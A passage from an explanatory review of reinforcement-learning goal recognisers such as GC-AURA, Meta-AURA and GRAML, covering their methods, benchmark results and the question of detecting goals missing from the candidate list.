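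The weights ignore walls, so a goal just behind a wall gets about the same weights as one just in front of it. In a second experiment, on a grid with two walls, GATLing scored 0.9 and GRAQL 0.8 with a tenth of the path visible. However, the experiment had only two goals, and with ten runs, a single run could account for the 0.1 difference. Shamir, Taylor and colleagues expect their way of combining values to fail where the values change abruptly from one state to the next, and they see no simple way to extend it to continuous movement.

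### One policy for every goal

A *goal-conditioned* policy takes the goal as an input along with the state, so one network can produce behaviour for many goals. During training, each attempt has a different goal. Elhadad and Mirsky also used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach somewhere the actor did get to. If the actor was supposed to reach C but stopped at (0,6), the network still learns something about reaching (0,6).

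*General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Elhadad, Morrissey and Mirsky, 2026) uses such a policy in a recogniser called GC-AURA. The observer adds a goal by entering its position. If the policy performs badly in that part of the space, the observer can train it a little more for the new goal, and the system can store the result in case the same goal returns. For continuous movement, the recogniser scores each goal by how closely the policy's actions match the actor's, much as GRAIL does, but averages absolute rather than squared differences.

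The team tested GC-AURA on a simulated robot arm with four possible targets, using only 10% of each path and various amounts of random movement. The shared policy took about 1,400 rounds of training to perform well, and a DRACO policy for a single target took about 400, so the shared policy needs less training in total once there are four or more goals. It was good enough for recognition much sooner, reaching an F₁ score of 1 on 20 problems after 600 rounds, while DRACO scored lower even after its full 400 rounds per goal. A recogniser only has to tell the goals apart, so it can often use a policy that would control the arm poorly.

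GC-AURA assumes the environment stays the same. The second system in the paper, Meta-AURA, also allows for changes such as new obstacles. It uses *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many related tasks to find a starting point from which it can learn the next task quickly. Meta-AURA still has to train for each new goal, but for less time. On a 9×9 grid, it reached a high reward after about 10 rounds, compared with about 100 for DRACO.

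The team gave every system more training than this before testing recognition, except Ramírez and Geffner's method, which needed none. Meta-AURA had about 100 rounds per goal, DRACO 350 and GRAQL 700. The table shows the F₁ scores.

| Path visible | Goals | Meta-AURA | DRACO | GRAQL | Ramírez and Geffner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
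| 30% | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Each row covers ten problems, so the difference between 0.90 and 1.00 may be one problem. The planner's low scores may overstate how poorly it did. In the first row, it scored 0.67 on every problem, which is what a recogniser would score by returning both goals every time. It had probably rated both goals equally likely.

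The planner took about 2 seconds per recognition and GRAQL about 0.1. If GRAQL takes 485 seconds to learn each of three goals and then saves 1.9 seconds per recognition, it needs roughly 770 recognitions to make up for the training time. This estimate is rough because the training time comes from a different experiment, but it suggests that an observer whose list changes often may be better off with a planner if a good domain model is available.

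Meta-AURA did particularly well in a maze with continuous movement. With 1% of the path visible, probably only a step or two, it had an F₁ score of 0.90, while DRACO had 0.40 despite receiving twice as much training per goal. With 3% visible, Meta-AURA scored 1.00 and DRACO 0.90. Both AURA systems need a simulator to train in before they observe the actor, and Meta-AURA also requires the old and new environments to have the same kinds of states and actions.

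### Adding a goal from one example

Shamir and Mirsky's system, GRAML, learns to judge whether two paths lead to the same goal, so adding a new goal takes only an example of someone pursuing it. During domain learning, the system trains actors to reach a set of base goals and records their paths. It pairs the paths and labels each pair 1 if both lead to the same goal and 0 if they don't. It also removes parts of the paths so that its network learns to handle missing observations.

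The network turns each path into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The similarity of two paths with embeddings v and v′ is

similarity(v, v′) = e^(−Σ |v_i − v′_i|)

The similarity between two embeddings is 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. It is 0.90 if their entries differ by a total of 0.1, and 0.05 if they differ by a total of 3. Training moves the embeddings of paths to the same goal closer together and those of paths to different goals further apart. In one maze, two paths to (8,8) had little in common as sequences of positions, but the network gave them similar embeddings.

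To recognise a goal, GRAML does the following:

1. It cuts the example paths for each listed goal to the length of the observed path.
2. It computes the embeddings of the examples and the observed path.
3. It averages the observed path's similarity to the examples for each goal.
4. It returns the goal with the highest average.

The examples can come from an expert or a planner. One version, GC-GRAML, generates them with a goal-conditioned policy, so the observer only has to name the goal. The other version, BG-GRAML, trains on separate policies for the base goals and needs an outside source of examples.

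Shamir and Mirsky compared GRAML with systems that score policies directly. The table gives the average accuracy over about 200 problems per environment, with one example per goal. GC-DRACO is a version of DRACO that uses one goal-conditioned policy.

| Environment | Systems compared | First 30% of the path | First 70% of the path | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | BG-GRAML / GRAQL | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
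| Mazes | BG-GRAML / DRACO | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.84 |
| Car park | GC-GRAML / GC-DRACO | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.54 | 0.89 / 0.71 |
| Robot arm | GC-GRAML / GC-DRACO | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

On the grids, GRAML was slightly less accurate than GRAQL, which had trained on the new goals. In the conference version of the paper, Shamir and Mirsky point out that separate policies can be very accurate when the actor behaves almost optimally, because they don't have to generalise from other goals. GRAML's clearest advantage was in the car park, where the system it was compared with also had to generalise.

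The reported adaptation times depend on where the examples come from. BG-GRAML's time was zero when an expert supplied the examples, but this leaves out the expert's work. When a planner supplied them, it took 75 seconds per goal on the grids. GC-GRAML took 36 seconds to prepare for a set of goals in the car park and 87 seconds for the robot arm. The systems that trained on the new goals took more than two hours.

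GRAML became more accurate with more base goals and, like other recognisers, less accurate with more candidate goals. Shamir and Mirsky warn that the choice of base goals also matters, because GRAML may not recognise goals in parts of the environment that the training paths leave out. This problem is more likely when the new goal is unexpected.

### Comparing the systems in one framework

These experiments used different tasks, amounts of training and measures of success. To make comparisons easier, Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025), in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, released two software libraries. One contains six recognisers (GRAQL, DRACO, GC-DRACO, GC-AURA and both versions of GRAML), and the other contains the environments. Gym is a widely used standard for simulated environments in reinforcement learning.

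Each test problem has a set of base goals for domain learning and three to nine new goals for recognition. Each new goal serves in turn as the actor's true goal, and the actors behave imperfectly. The recogniser receives 30%, 50%, 70% or all of the path, either as consecutive steps from the start or as a random selection of steps. The software records accuracy and the time spent in each phase. It also includes trained actors, so a researcher can test a new recogniser without retraining the actors.

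The table shows some of the published results. Each cell gives the accuracy after half the path, followed by the accuracy after the whole path.

| Environment | GC-GRAML | BG-GRAML | GC-AURA | DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 98%, 90% | 95%, 88% | 84%, 98% | 86%, 98% |
| Car park | 62%, 85% | 88%, 92% | 53%, 53% | 95%, 95% |
| Maze with four rooms | 74%, 97% | 80%, 96% | 22%, 22% | 79%, 87% |
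| Maze with an obstacle | 52%, 60% | 42%, 80% | 25%, 25% | 81%, 87% |

GC-AURA's results are surprisingly poor outside the robot arm. Its accuracy in the mazes is close to the 20% expected from guessing among five goals, and seeing more of the path makes no difference. The shared policy may not have trained for long enough. The benchmark gave goal-conditioned policies 1 million steps, whereas Elhadad and Mirsky's policy for a similar maze needed about 2 million updates. But this may not fully explain the results, since GC-GRAML also relies on a goal-conditioned policy and reached 97% in the maze with four rooms. Perhaps a poor policy can still produce examples that the network can tell apart.

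DRACO, which trains on every new goal, did best in the car park and in the maze with an obstacle. Fast adaptation can therefore reduce accuracy a lot in some environments and hardly at all in others. An observer would need to test a recogniser on new goals in the intended environment before relying on it.

### Could these systems reject the whole list?

None of these recognisers can indicate that the actor's goal is missing from the list, but several compute scores that an observer could use to detect this. GRAML's similarity is a good candidate because it doesn't depend on which other goals are on the list. For example, an observer using a threshold of 0.5 would conclude that the goal is missing if the most similar goal on the list scored 0.05. Once an example of the new goal became available, the observer could add it without retraining the network.

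In Shamir and Mirsky's experiments, the true goal was always on the list, so they give no evidence of how similar a path to an unlisted goal would be to the listed examples. There is reason to expect difficulties, because the network learns to separate the base goals from each other, and nothing in its training determines where it will place a path to an unfamiliar goal. Such a path could end up right next to a listed goal.

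Having only one example per goal could cause false alarms. Suppose two routes around an obstacle are equally good, and the only example uses the left one. An actor who goes right may look unfamiliar unless the network has learned to treat the two routes alike. A second example would help, but averaging the similarities could hide the match. If the actor's path has a similarity of 0.90 to one example and 0.05 to the other, the average is 0.475, just below the threshold. It would be better to base rejection on the highest similarity.

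Withholding goals would work here too. The designer could leave some base goals out of training and set the threshold using paths to those goals. A researcher could test rejection in the Gym framework by removing the true goal from each new set.

GRNet might also suggest what the missing goal is, because it scores every fact in the domain, not only those in the listed goals. In the example with the words RED, BED and SAD, an actor spelling BAD might lead the network to score "B on A" and "A on D" highly. No listed word contains both facts, so the observer would have reason to doubt the list and a candidate to add to it. Chiari and colleagues use the scores only to choose from the list. They trained the network on randomly generated planning problems, so it may score facts less reliably when people choose the goals.
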